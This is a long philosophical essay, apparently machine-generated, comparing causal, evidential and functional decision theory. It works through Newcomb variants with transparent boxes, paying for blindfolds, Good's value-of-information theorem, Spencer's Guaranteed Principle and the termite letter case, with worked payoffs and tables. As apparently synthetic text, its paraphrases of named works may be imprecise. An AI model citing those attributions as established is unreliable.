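Gary Drescher devised a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box if it forecast that, on seeing both boxes full, she would leave the $1,000 behind. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is the hitchhiker's problem again. In each case, someone gives the agent a benefit worth $1,000,000 only if they expect her to give up $1,000 once she has it. Many people would pay the driver and yet take both boxes, perhaps because it seems wrong to cheat someone who saved your life but not to disappoint a predictor.

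Both theories tell her to take both boxes once she has looked. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, she can expect $11,000, against $990,000 if she is bound to take only the second box. The sums are the same when that box is closed, but in that case an EDT agent would take only the second box without being bound. When the box is open, she needs the binding as much as a CDT agent does, and she will stay willing to pay for it longer than a CDT agent will.

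| When the offer comes | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the forecast | Pays up to $979,000 to be bound | Pays up to $979,000 to be bound |
| After the forecast, before she looks | Pays up to $1,000 to stay free | Pays up to $979,000 to be bound |
| After she looks | Pays up to $1,000 to stay free | Pays up to $1,000 to stay free |

The middle row assumes that the predictor foresaw how she would respond to the offer. By the time she gets the offer, binding herself cannot cause the box to be filled. The EDT agent pays anyway, because accepting is strong evidence that the box is already full.

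This is awkward for anyone who wants to use the options principle to argue for EDT. Unlike a CDT agent who pays before the forecast, the EDT agent in the middle row can't say that her payment helps to put the million in the box. She can correctly reply that the simple proof doesn't apply, because her two menus differ in more than their options. Her credence that the box is full is 0.99 if she is bound and 0.01 if she isn't. But the CDT agent could give the same reply in the original problem.

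### Paying not to look

A blindfold would help the EDT agent as much as being bound would. If she can't see into the boxes, she faces the original problem, where she takes one box and expects $990,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. If the predictor never makes mistakes and someone threatens to tell her the forecast, she would pay up to $998,999 to keep him quiet, according to the blog post *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems*.

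The blindfolded agent has paid to avoid learning something that would change her choice, which isn't the same as paying to have fewer options, since she can still take one box or both.

The usual reason for thinking this irrational is Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes an expected utility maximiser worse off in expectation. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. Let E range over the things the agent might learn by looking, and x over her options. Good's theorem rests on the inequality

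Σ C(E) × [max of EU(x | E)] ≥ max of [Σ C(E) × EU(x | E)].

On the left, she chooses the best option for each thing she might learn, while on the right she has to choose one option for all of them. The left side can't be smaller, because she could always choose that same option whatever she learned.

The street vendor, for example, can expect $64 if she has to load her cart knowing only that the chance of a dry day is 0.6. Suppose she can first hear a forecast that is right 80% of the time, whatever the weather. If she loads ice cream when it says dry and umbrellas when it says rain, she can expect

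0.48 × $100 + 0.08 × $10 + 0.12 × $20 + 0.32 × $110 = $86.40.

Ahmed and Salow explain in *Don't Look Now* how information of this kind resembles having more options. With two goods and two possible forecasts, the vendor has four plans for which good to load after each forecast. Two of them load the same good either way, so they amount to her original options. If she could simply pick a plan, hearing the forecast would only add to her options, and the proof from the first section would apply.

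Good's theorem also assumes that looking does not use up money or time, make her miss opportunities, or affect anything that the success of her choice depends on. She must maximise expected utility and update her beliefs by *conditionalisation*, which means that her new credence in a claim is her old credence in it given what she has learned. The things she might learn must also be mutually exclusive.

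The proof of Good's theorem uses the same credences C(E) on both sides, and EDT agents can't always do this when a predictor is involved. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a standard Newcomb problem in which the agent may first look inside the closed box, and the predictor has taken her response to this offer into account. If she looks, she will take both boxes, so with a 99% reliable predictor she should expect to see an empty box. If she takes one box without looking, the chance that it is empty is only 1%. Looking is therefore strong evidence that the box is empty, so according to EDT she should decline the offer.

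CDT agents also sometimes avoid free information. In another of Schwarz's examples, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes an agent would take if she had no evidence about them, and has put $1 in that box. A friend offers the agent a note saying where the dollar is, and she thinks the note has a 90% chance of being right. If she doesn't read it, she can expect to find the dollar. If she reads it, she will do what it says and can expect only 90 cents. A CDT agent would therefore pay up to 10 cents not to read it.

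Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming for an agent to avoid information, since she could just disregard any that she expects to mislead her. Ahmed and Salow doubt that Good's theorem is as obvious as it looks, and give an example without a predictor. A clock has one hand, which points to one of 60 unmarked positions, and a glance tells you where it is only to within one position either way. You may buy a bet that pays $1 if the position is odd, or one that pays $1 if it is even, for 60 cents each. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves you with 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even, so you bet on even and lose. You would buy the losing bet wherever the hand was, so you should pay not to look. The example depends on the disputed claim that people can't always tell exactly what their evidence is, but it suggests that an agent can avoid information without having a faulty way of choosing.

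The charge against the blindfolded EDT agent is harder to dismiss, because she will be able to see exactly what is in the boxes. She pays because she knows what she would do if she saw it. Spencer says that a rational agent never needs to protect herself from her own dispositions to choose. If we took this as a general test, both EDT and CDT would fail it.

### Why EDT passes the narrower test

The Guaranteed Principle is weaker and requires only that a rational agent prefer a decision that guarantees some sum to one that forces a smaller sum. EDT agents satisfy it, which we can show with a rule that Spencer uses to calculate the value of Room 2. The rule is that if an event could happen in several ways, its V-value is the average of the V-values of those ways, weighted by how likely each is given the event.

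Suppose an agent knows that some particular option on a later menu yields n dollars. Before choosing she may learn various things, but whatever she learns, she will still know this. At that point the option has a V-value of n. EDT tells her to choose an option with the highest V-value, so whatever she chooses will be worth at least n to her. Her present value for facing the menu is

V(face it) = Σ C(x and E | face it) × V(x and E and face it),

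where the sum runs over everything she might learn and then choose. Every value with any weight in this average is at least n, so the average is too. A decision that forces m dollars is worth m, which is less than n. She therefore prefers the decision with the guarantee.

CDT agents can't use this argument because the value they place on a later choice isn't an average of the values they will give the options when they choose. In Two Rooms, a CDT agent who is evenly divided between the boxes values each at $50 once she is inside, but at the door she values going in at about $0. An EDT agent values each box at about $0 both at the door and inside. She expects to take the envelope, so she values going in at $40.

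The proof needs several of Spencer's assumptions. The agent must know who and where she is, that she will follow EDT, that her utilities won't change, and that she won't forget anything. She must update her credences by conditionalising on everything she learns. She must also be able to value the guaranteed option even if she is certain that she won't take it, although credences conditional on taking it are normally undefined in that case. And if she might learn any of infinitely many things, her credences must be *conglomerable*, which rules out cases where her credence in a claim lies outside the range of credences she might have after learning one of them.

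The proof allows her to pay to be bound or blindfolded. When she pays $979,000 for a blindfold, she still expects to end up with $11,000, the same as if she had looked. To violate the Guaranteed Principle, she would have to accept a known sum smaller than one she could be sure of getting. She is sure to get at least $1,000 by taking both transparent boxes, and EDT never recommends accepting less than that to avoid them.

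So the Guaranteed Principle separates EDT from CDT, but the general idea that nobody should want fewer options does not. A defender of EDT can't support the Guaranteed Principle by saying that it is always irrational to prefer fewer options, because EDT itself sometimes recommends that preference. She needs a reason that applies only when an option's payoff is known in advance, such as that no predictor can lower it.

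*A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* argues that every theory has to give something up here. If preferences are transitive and vary smoothly with probabilities, no theory can satisfy all of the following:

- An agent should prefer one act to another if she would prefer it whatever she learned about matters that her choice doesn't influence.
- She should satisfy the Guaranteed Principle.
- If she is certain what each of two acts will get her, she should prefer the one that gets her more.

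EDT violates the requirement about what she might learn, as the blindfold case shows, and CDT violates the Guaranteed Principle. The post favors dropping the requirement about certain outcomes, though that requirement sounds like the hardest of the three to reject.

### Choosing the output of a function

Yudkowsky and Soares's *functional decision theory* (FDT) rejects it. Under FDT, an agent treats her way of making decisions as a fixed mathematical function that takes her situation and returns a choice. She asks which output would have the best results, including the results wherever someone else computes or predicts the same output.

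Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and a good predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both are adding 6,288 and 1,048, we can't sensibly imagine one correctly showing a different answer while the other stays the same. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. A prediction of the agent's choice depends on her decision function in this way, but a lesion that makes people want to smoke doesn't. So an FDT agent takes one box in the original Newcomb problem, like an EDT agent, and smokes in the lesion case, like a CDT agent.

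In the hitchhiker's problem, she compares two outputs for when she is standing in town. If the output is "pay", the driver will probably see an honest promise, and her expected payoff is $989,010. If it is "refuse", her expected payoff is $10,000. She pays, even though she is already safe. In Arbital's description, she reasons in town that if she had not chosen to pay, she would have died in the desert.

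She doesn't need to bind herself, because she already does what she would have bound herself to do. For the same reason, she takes one box when both are transparent and full, and never needs a blindfold. Unlike an agent who follows policy-CDT, she makes the same choice whether the predictor made its forecast before or after her first decision.

FDT has a large gap. If an agent's function outputs "pay" in a given situation, that is a mathematical fact, so asking what would happen if it output "refuse" is like asking what would happen if 6,288 and 1,048 had a different sum. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no satisfactory account of such questions, though they note that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, replies that when mathematicians suppose something false, they accept whatever follows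 from it, and everything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if FDT recommended taking both boxes, the second box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. Until someone specifies which consequences to count, FDT's advice in these problems depends on our sense of what the predictor would have done.

### Sticking to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen had earlier proposed a non-mathematical way for an agent to manage without binding herself. A *resolute* agent makes the plan that looks best at the start and then carries it out because it was her plan, even where she would choose differently if she were starting fresh. A *sophisticated* agent instead forecasts her later choices and plans around them.

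*Timeless Decision Theory* reports one of McClennen's examples. Ann moves first and Bob second. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Ann defects | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever Ann has done, Bob gets more by defecting. Ann can see this, so she defects and each gets 2. If Bob could bind himself to answer cooperation with cooperation, and Ann knew it, she would cooperate and he would get 3. He should therefore pay up to 1 to be bound. If Bob is resolute and Ann can tell, he gets 3 without paying. In *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), a chapter of *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen complains more generally that a sophisticated agent will hire an entrepreneur for a service she could have performed herself for free.

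McClennen considers the objection that resolute plans are never really available, because people can make resolutions but will choose whatever looks best when the time comes to carry them out. This seems too strong as a claim about what people can do, since nothing prevents the traveller from handing over $1,000 in town. The serious question is whether she has any *reason* to, given that she wants only money and safety and is already safe.

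A defender of CDT might borrow the idea of resoluteness for Two Rooms, so that the agent resolves at the door to take the envelope, enters Room 2 and sticks to her resolution. *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* objects that a resolute agent would also leave $1,000 behind when faced with two transparent boxes, provided she had known in advance that she would face them. A defender who finds that absurd can't appeal to resoluteness only where it helps CDT.

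### Choosing what is known to be worse

Schwarz thinks FDT's advice is "insane" in some cases. Suppose a man can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and will never be in such a situation again. Under FDT, he should refuse, because blackmailers who can predict people's choices tend not to blackmail people who would refuse. Schwarz answers that the man has already been blackmailed and can't now choose not to be. Schwarz admits that this won't persuade anyone who doesn't already share his judgment.

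The same complaint seems stronger when the stakes are reversed. *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* adapts a case from the philosopher William MacAskill in which an agent can take the left box for free or the right one for $100. A predictor has put a bomb in the left box if it forecast that she would take the right box after hearing that there was a bomb, or that she would take it after hearing that there wasn't. She hears that there is a bomb. If the predictor is reliable enough, FDT implies that she should take the left box, even though she will burn to death.

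The reply is that agents who would do this almost never have to. Suppose again that a life is worth $1,000,000, and let the predictor be wrong with probability ε. On average, someone who always takes the left box loses ε × $1,000,000, and someone who pays when there is a bomb loses (1 − ε) × $100. Always taking the left box is cheaper if the predictor is wrong less than about once in 10,000 times. The unlucky FDT agent made a good bet and lost, and we don't usually call a bet irrational for that reason.

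But we do call it irrational to go on with a bet after learning that it has lost, if we can still get out for $100. David Gauthier's view allows for this because, as the post describes it, an agent should abandon a commitment if keeping it would leave her worse off than if she had never made one. She would pay the driver, because that is much better than being left in the desert, but she would also pay $100 to avoid the bomb.

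Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly on the ground that FDT agents get more of what they want. Schwarz answers that this depends on what we compare. Among people already facing two full boxes, those who follow CDT leave with $1,000 more. FDT agents do better only if we count their better chance of facing full boxes. Schwarz also describes a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, and who thinks his father followed FDT in the same situation. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he is glad to exist. So under FDT he should have children and be miserable, while a CDT agent in his position has none and lives better.

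Schwarz suggests that we can get most of FDT's benefits by changing what agents care about. A CDT agent who is proud enough to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer will refuse to pay, and people who know this will rarely blackmail her. A traveller who would rather lose $1,000 than cheat her rescuer can honestly promise to pay, whichever theory she follows. This doesn't help a purely selfish traveller, but it is probably how most real people would get out of the desert, and it may explain why paying the driver seems so much more sensible than leaving money in a transparent box.

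Schwarz's complaint also bears on whether FDT keeps the Guaranteed Principle. Suppose an FDT agent sees two full transparent boxes, and before she chooses, a bystander offers her $1,000,500 to walk away from them. The predictor forecast only what she would do if she had to choose between the boxes. She knows that she would leave the $1,000 behind, so staying is worth $1,000,000 to her, and she accepts the offer. Yet she could have stayed and taken $1,001,000. She has preferred a decision that forces $1,000,500 on her to one that seems to guarantee her $1,001,000. A CDT or EDT agent would not do this.

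Her defender can deny that the boxes guarantee $1,001,000. A guarantee depends on what an option *would* yield if she chose it, and according to FDT, the million would probably never have been there if she were to take both boxes. Schwarz objects to this use of "would". If someone is looking at an ordinary empty box and asks what she would get by taking only that box, the natural answer is an empty box. He grants that when the predictor is highly reliable, we can also read the question so that the right answer is a million dollars. But the ordinary reading is still available, and when the predictor is less reliable, it is much more salient than the other.

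## Whether the principle applies when a predictor is involved

Nearly every case in which a CDT agent pays to lose an option involves a predictor, and a defender of CDT can reply that the options principle doesn't apply there. The simple proof compares a menu with the same menu plus an option, with everything else equal. If a predictor knows what the agent would do with the extra option, the forecast and the payoffs may differ between the two menus, so everything else isn't equal. On this view, the CDT agent is no more irrational than the ferry owner, who gave up an option because her rival knew she had it.

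### How the setting changes with the menu

*Harmful Options* argues that someone who is doing X can always keep doing X when a worse alternative turns up. The reply is that X may no longer be the same. Suppose a landlord offers a tenant $2,000 to move out, and she refuses. He now knows that the flat is worth more than that to her, so he raises her rent. She was free to refuse the offer, but receiving it still left her worse off.

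Other people, including the landlord, are part of the world, and what matters here is that they behave differently when the agent has more options. *How Often Does Taking Away Options Help?* gives the example of chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Removing one driver's steering wheel helps that driver, because the other then has to swerve.

We can measure how much of a case this explains. Let W(M) and W(N) be what an agent expects to get from a short menu M and a longer menu N, given how she will choose and how others treat her. Let W\*(M) be what she would expect from the short menu in the setting that goes with the long one. In Newcomb's problem, for example, this is what she would expect if she could take only the closed box but the predictor thought she could take both. Then

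W(N) − W(M) = [W(N) − W\*(M)] + [W\*(M) − W(M)].

The left-hand bracket is the *options effect*, the difference the extra options make when the setting stays the same. The right-hand bracket is the *setting effect*, the difference the new setting makes. If the agent expects to choose well by her present judgment, the simple proof implies that the options effect is never negative, but it implies nothing about the setting effect.

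For a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem, the option of taking both boxes has an options effect of $11,000 − $10,000 = $1,000 and a setting effect of $10,000 − $990,000 = −$980,000. For the ferry owner, the option of sharing the market has an options effect of $4 million and a setting effect of −$10 million. In both cases the option is useful in itself, and the agent pays to lose it only because of the setting that comes with it.

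A problem can have this structure even without a predictor. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* discusses a bet that Arif Ahmed devised for someone who is highly confident that the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does. Kment simplifies the example by supposing that she is certain of this. Let P be the claim that the state of the universe at noon yesterday, together with the laws, ensures that she will keep her arm down now.

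| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| She raises her arm | $10 | −$1 |
| She keeps it down | $1 | −$10 |

Raising her arm is better by $9 whether P is true or false, and she can't change yesterday, so CDT tells her to raise it. But she loses $1 if she raises it, since P is then false, and wins $1 if she keeps it down, since P is then true. So if someone had offered before that noon to tie her arm down for the bet, she should have been willing to pay up to $2. The options effect of being able to raise her arm is $9, and the setting effect is −$11.

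Kment thinks CDT goes wrong here because it has the agent consider what would happen if she kept her arm down even though the past had ruled that out. On Kment's theory, she should instead evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with the facts her decision doesn't affect. An agent who is certain that such facts determine her choice should follow EDT, one who is certain they don't should follow CDT, and one who is unsure should take a weighted average of the two. Someone certain that the past had settled her choice would therefore take one box in Newcomb's problem and wouldn't pay to be bound. But Kment thinks problems like the Frustrater reveal a different fault in CDT, and doesn't claim to have corrected it.

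### More control and worse cards

Schwarz gives an example of an agent who does worse because she has more control. A predictor has put $100 in a closed box if it forecast that she would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A second, transparent box is empty. She can take only the closed box, take both, or let a fair coin decide between these. The predictor always foresees which of the three she will do, but not how the coin will land. Before she sees what is in the closed box, she must bet on whether the predictor foresaw how many boxes she took. If she bets that it was right, she wins $25 or loses $75. If she bets that it was wrong, she wins $75 or loses $25. The table gives her total winnings, averaged over heads and tails if she tosses the coin.

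| | Closed box holds $100 | Closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bets "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bets "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bets "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bets "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |
| Coin, bets "right" | $75 | −$25 |
| Coin, bets "wrong" | $125 | $25 |

Schwarz considers a form of CDT that accepts only ratifiable choices and picks the best of them if there are several. If an agent who follows it makes the two choices separately, she can settle on taking one box, be sure that it holds $100, and then bet that the predictor was right. She gets $125.

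If she can choose both steps at once, she can't settle on this plan. Once she was sure she would follow it, she would be sure that the box held $100, and she would expect more, $175, from taking both boxes and betting "wrong". The only plan that stays best once she has settled on it is to toss the coin and bet "wrong". The box then has an even chance of holding $100, so she expects $75. Before the forecast, she should therefore pay up to $50 not to have the extra control.

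The control does her no harm if the contents of the box are held fixed. If the box holds $100, she expects $125 either way. If it is empty, she expects to win $25 with the control and would lose $75 without it. Schwarz compares this to a card game in which more control lets her play the hand she has at least as well, but makes it likely that she has a worse hand. The options effect is $50 and the setting effect is −$100.

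Schwarz also proves that this has nearly always happened when this form of CDT approves a whole plan but not each of its steps. The exceptions are some odd cases in which the agent can't foresee her later choices. This result doesn't help with Two Rooms, where this form of CDT approves no plan because none stays best once the agent is sure she will follow it.

### The cases compared

EDT has a difficulty of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a homeowner who has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. A predictor that never lies or makes mistakes finds out whether the rumour is true. It sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if either the house is sound and she will pay on receiving the letter, or the house has termites and she won't pay. The letter explains this rule.

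An EDT agent who receives the letter pays, because paying is conclusive evidence that her house is sound. A CDT agent refuses, because paying can't get rid of termites. An EDT agent who foresees that she would pay would rather be unable to. If the rumour has an even chance of being true, being able to pay costs her an average of $500 and does nothing for the house. She should therefore pay up to $500, before the letter comes, to lose that option.

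The next table compares this case with the earlier ones. For Two Rooms, it assumes that Room 1 is locked, that the Frustrater is right 99% of the time, and that the agent can pay to have the boxes removed. The figures for Ulysses and Dicing with Death are in units of utility and exclude the discomfort of the ropes and the merchant's fee.

| Case | Who pays, and when | Options effect | Setting effect | Assumption of the proof that fails | Known payoff on both menus? |
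|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulysses | Anyone like him, before the song | −90 | 0 | She expects to choose well | Yes, 100 |
| Ferry owner | CDT and EDT agents, before the rival decides | +$4 million | −$10 million | Credences stay the same | No |
| Newcomb's problem | CDT agents, before the forecast | +$1,000 | −$980,000 | Credences stay the same | No |
| Newcomb's problem, both boxes transparent | CDT agents before the forecast, EDT agents until they look | +$1,000 | −$980,000 | Credences stay the same | No |
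| Two Rooms | CDT agents, after the forecast | −$39 | 0 | She expects to choose well | Yes, $40 |
| Adversarial Offer | CDT agents, after the forecast | −$0.25 | 0 | She expects to choose well | Yes, $0 |
| Dicing with Death | CDT agents, after the forecast | About −5 | 0 | She expects to choose well | No, but the coin's odds are known |
| Bet after two idle buttons | CDT agents, while choosing a button | −$25 | 0 | She expects to choose well | Yes, $0 |
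| Termite letter | EDT agents, until the letter comes | −$500 | 0 | She expects to choose well | No |

"She expects to choose well" means, as before, that she expects to choose well by her present judgment.

The reply that appeals to predictors explains why the agent pays to have fewer options in both versions of Newcomb's problem. She pays because her circumstances are worse when she has more options, as the ferry owner's were.

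The reply doesn't explain Two Rooms or the Adversarial Offer. Taking the envelope in Two Rooms pays the same whatever the forecast, and so does buying nothing in the Adversarial Offer. In Schwarz's terms, the agent has the same cards with either menu but plays them worse when she has more options. A CDT agent at the door of Room 2 resembles Ulysses in the table, not the ferry owner.

Predictors were an exception to the principle because they can change what the agent's existing options are worth. They don't do so in these two problems, so a defender of CDT can't use that reason to exempt every problem with a predictor.

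The reply doesn't explain the termite letter either. Whether the house has termites doesn't depend on the agent's menu, and the letter costs her nothing unless she pays. So EDT can also lead an agent to pay for fewer options when no change in the setting explains why. The letter doesn't violate Spencer's Guaranteed Principle, because before it arrives she doesn't know what she would end up with if she refused to pay.

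### Protection from one's own later choice

A defender of CDT can accept all this and still defend the payment. At the door of Room 2, the agent can only forecast her later choice. If it is certain that she will take an empty box, paying to avoid that is as sensible as taking an umbrella when rain is certain.

Spencer agrees with defenders of CDT that the payment is sensible if the agent is going to take a box, so they disagree only about whether a rational agent would take one. Solomon offers defenders the argument that, unless we appeal to caution, the only reason to think she must take the envelope is that people who take a box usually get less than $40. That reason treats the choice of a box as evidence of where the money is, and defenders of CDT already reject that kind of reasoning.

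But they reject this evidence only for an act the agent is now choosing. At the door, she uses it to conclude that Room 2 is worth less than $35, yet inside the room she gives it no weight. CDT treats present and future acts differently, which explains this change but doesn't show that an agent should reason this way when she has learned nothing new about where the money is.

Spencer answers that a rational agent never needs protection from her own dispositions to choose. This isn't true in every case, since the ferry owner's disposition to share the market is rational and she still pays to be rid of it. Spencer needs the narrower claim that a rational agent doesn't need protection from a disposition if nobody's response to it makes her existing options worse. EDT violates even this claim in the termite letter case, so someone who uses this claim against CDT can't then recommend EDT.

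The narrower claim may beg the question against CDT. A defender of CDT thinks that taking either box is rational, and that an agent who foresees this has good reason to stay out of the room. On that view, rational agents sometimes need protection from their own rational choices, so an opponent of CDT can't merely assert that they don't.

But Spencer's premise is the Guaranteed Principle, and the remark about protection only explains where the CDT agent went wrong. The principle isn't circular, since someone can find it plausible before hearing of the Frustrater. It is less neutral than it looks, however, because its appeal comes from the thought that an agent can ignore options she doesn't want. A CDT agent in Room 2 can ignore the boxes, but she won't, and she believes she would be wrong to. The principle applies to her only if her ability to take the $40 matters more than her prediction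 that she won't.

A committed defender of CDT can therefore keep the theory by rejecting the principle, but rejecting it is harder to justify in Two Rooms than in the other cases. A defender of the ferry owner can point to her rival, and a defender of the agent with the idle buttons can point to what she learns by pressing one. In Two Rooms, the only available explanation is that CDT recommends taking a box, which is what the critic was questioning.

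One of the defender's own arguments may seem to favour Room 2. Kment describes an argument that the agent in Newcomb's problem should take both boxes because she knows she would take both if she knew what was in the closed one. Similarly, an agent at the door who knew where the Frustrater had put the money would enter Room 2, wherever the money was. The defender can answer that the informed agent would enter because she would know which box to take, whereas the real agent will probably take the wrong one. That answer seems right, but it means that what an agent would do with more information isn't always a guide to what she should do now.

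Spencer concedes that one-boxers in Newcomb's problem might reject the Guaranteed Principle, just as they reject causal dominance. Yudkowsky and Soares reject causal dominance because it compares acts while holding the forecast fixed. They argue that each way of imagining a different choice has its own version of dominance, so dominance can't decide between theories. The same could be true of guarantees, since what an option guarantees depends on what it would yield if the agent chose it. An FDT agent facing two full transparent boxes can therefore deny that they guarantee her $1,001,000.

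She can't say the same about the envelope, because it would yield $40 according to CDT, EDT and FDT. So someone who rejects the principle in general can still think the principle gives the right answer in Two Rooms.

### Which problems are fair tests

One could also discount these cases as rigged against rational people. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and later David Lewis, said this about Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem can be unfair. A mind reader could give $1,000,000 only to people who follow EDT, or only to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Any theory does badly where someone penalises people for following it, so a theory isn't refuted just because its followers sometimes end up poorer.

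On one definition, a problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in that problem. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard, because the predictor rewards anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. Arbital contrasts this predictor with two unfair ones. One hits followers of causal decision theory with a sledgehammer whatever they choose. The other fills the box only for people whose reason for taking one box is that "one-boxing" comes first alphabetically.

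This standard is hard to make precise, as Yudkowsky and Soares admit. Suppose someone has a copy of a particular FDT agent and penalises anyone who does the same as the copy. The penalty depends only on behaviour, but that agent will always lose, while agents who follow other theories may win. A fairer comparison would have each agent try to act differently from a copy of herself. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for turning a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another.

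Defenders of CDT can also reject the standard. According to Arbital, each theory has its own idea of fairness. CDT counts a problem as fair if the results depend only on the agent's physical act and not on anyone's prediction of it. CDT agents always do as well as anyone in such problems. FDT also counts a problem as fair when the results depend on how the agent is disposed to behave, including what others can predict about her behavior. Newcomb's problem is fair by FDT's standard but not by CDT's, so calling it unfair just restates the disagreement about whether the agent should consider what her choice indicates about the prediction.

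Two Rooms is fair by either standard if we compare what the agents receive. A CDT agent takes the $35 in Room 1, and an EDT agent takes the $40 in the envelope. Neither opens a box, so the prediction doesn't affect either payoff. The CDT agent could have taken the $40 instead, whatever the Frustrater had predicted.

We can also apply Sjölander's test, which imagines a policymaker who decides which theory everyone follows. In Newcomb's problem, the result depended on how much the policymaker's decision would change the forecasts, but in Two Rooms it doesn't. Making CDT agents follow EDT would raise their winnings from $35 to $40 even if the Frustrater never noticed the change. In the Adversarial Offer, the same change would save them the 20 cents they pay on Monday, whatever the seller had forecast.

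Some defenders of CDT say instead that problems like these are too strange to matter. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that people who can make money from CDT agents have an incentive to set such problems up. This complaint is an old one. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* (Weirich 1986) discusses William Harper's rule that an agent should choose among ratifiable options. When no option is ratifiable, as in Death in Damascus, the rule works only if the agent can randomise. Harper said the rule need not cover cases where the agent can't randomise, which he called pathological. Weirich replies that some choices in those cases still seem rational, and that a complete rule should recommend them.

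Weirich proposes such a rule. An option A is *opposed* if another option B looks better when the agent supposes she will choose A, and there is no way back from B to A. A way back is a series of switches, each to an option that looks at least as good as the one she then supposes she will choose. Under the rule, she should discard opposed options and choose whichever remaining option she would expect to do best by choosing.

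In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, taking both boxes looks better to an agent than taking one, and if she supposes that she will take both, she has no reason to switch back. Taking one box is therefore opposed, and Weirich's rule recommends taking both. In the Frustrater, if she supposes that she will take the envelope, a box looks better. But if she supposes that she will take that box, it is probably empty, so the envelope looks better again. Neither the envelope nor the boxes are opposed, and she expects to do best with the envelope, so the rule recommends it. An agent who knows that she follows this rule will enter Room 2. She will also turn down the Adversarial Offer without paying to avoid it.

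So someone can take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and satisfy the Guaranteed Principle in Two Rooms without making an exception for predictors. But Weirich's rule has at least one awkward result. In Borchert and Spencer's combined problem, an agent can take an envelope for free or pay $20 for it, and one predictor has added $40 if it predicted that she would pay. If she expects to pay, taking the envelope for free looks better. If she expects to take it for free, a box looks better. If she expects to take the box, even paying for the envelope looks better, because the box is probably empty. Since this sequence leads back to paying, paying isn't opposed, and Weirich's rule requires her to pay $20 for an envelope she could have for free.
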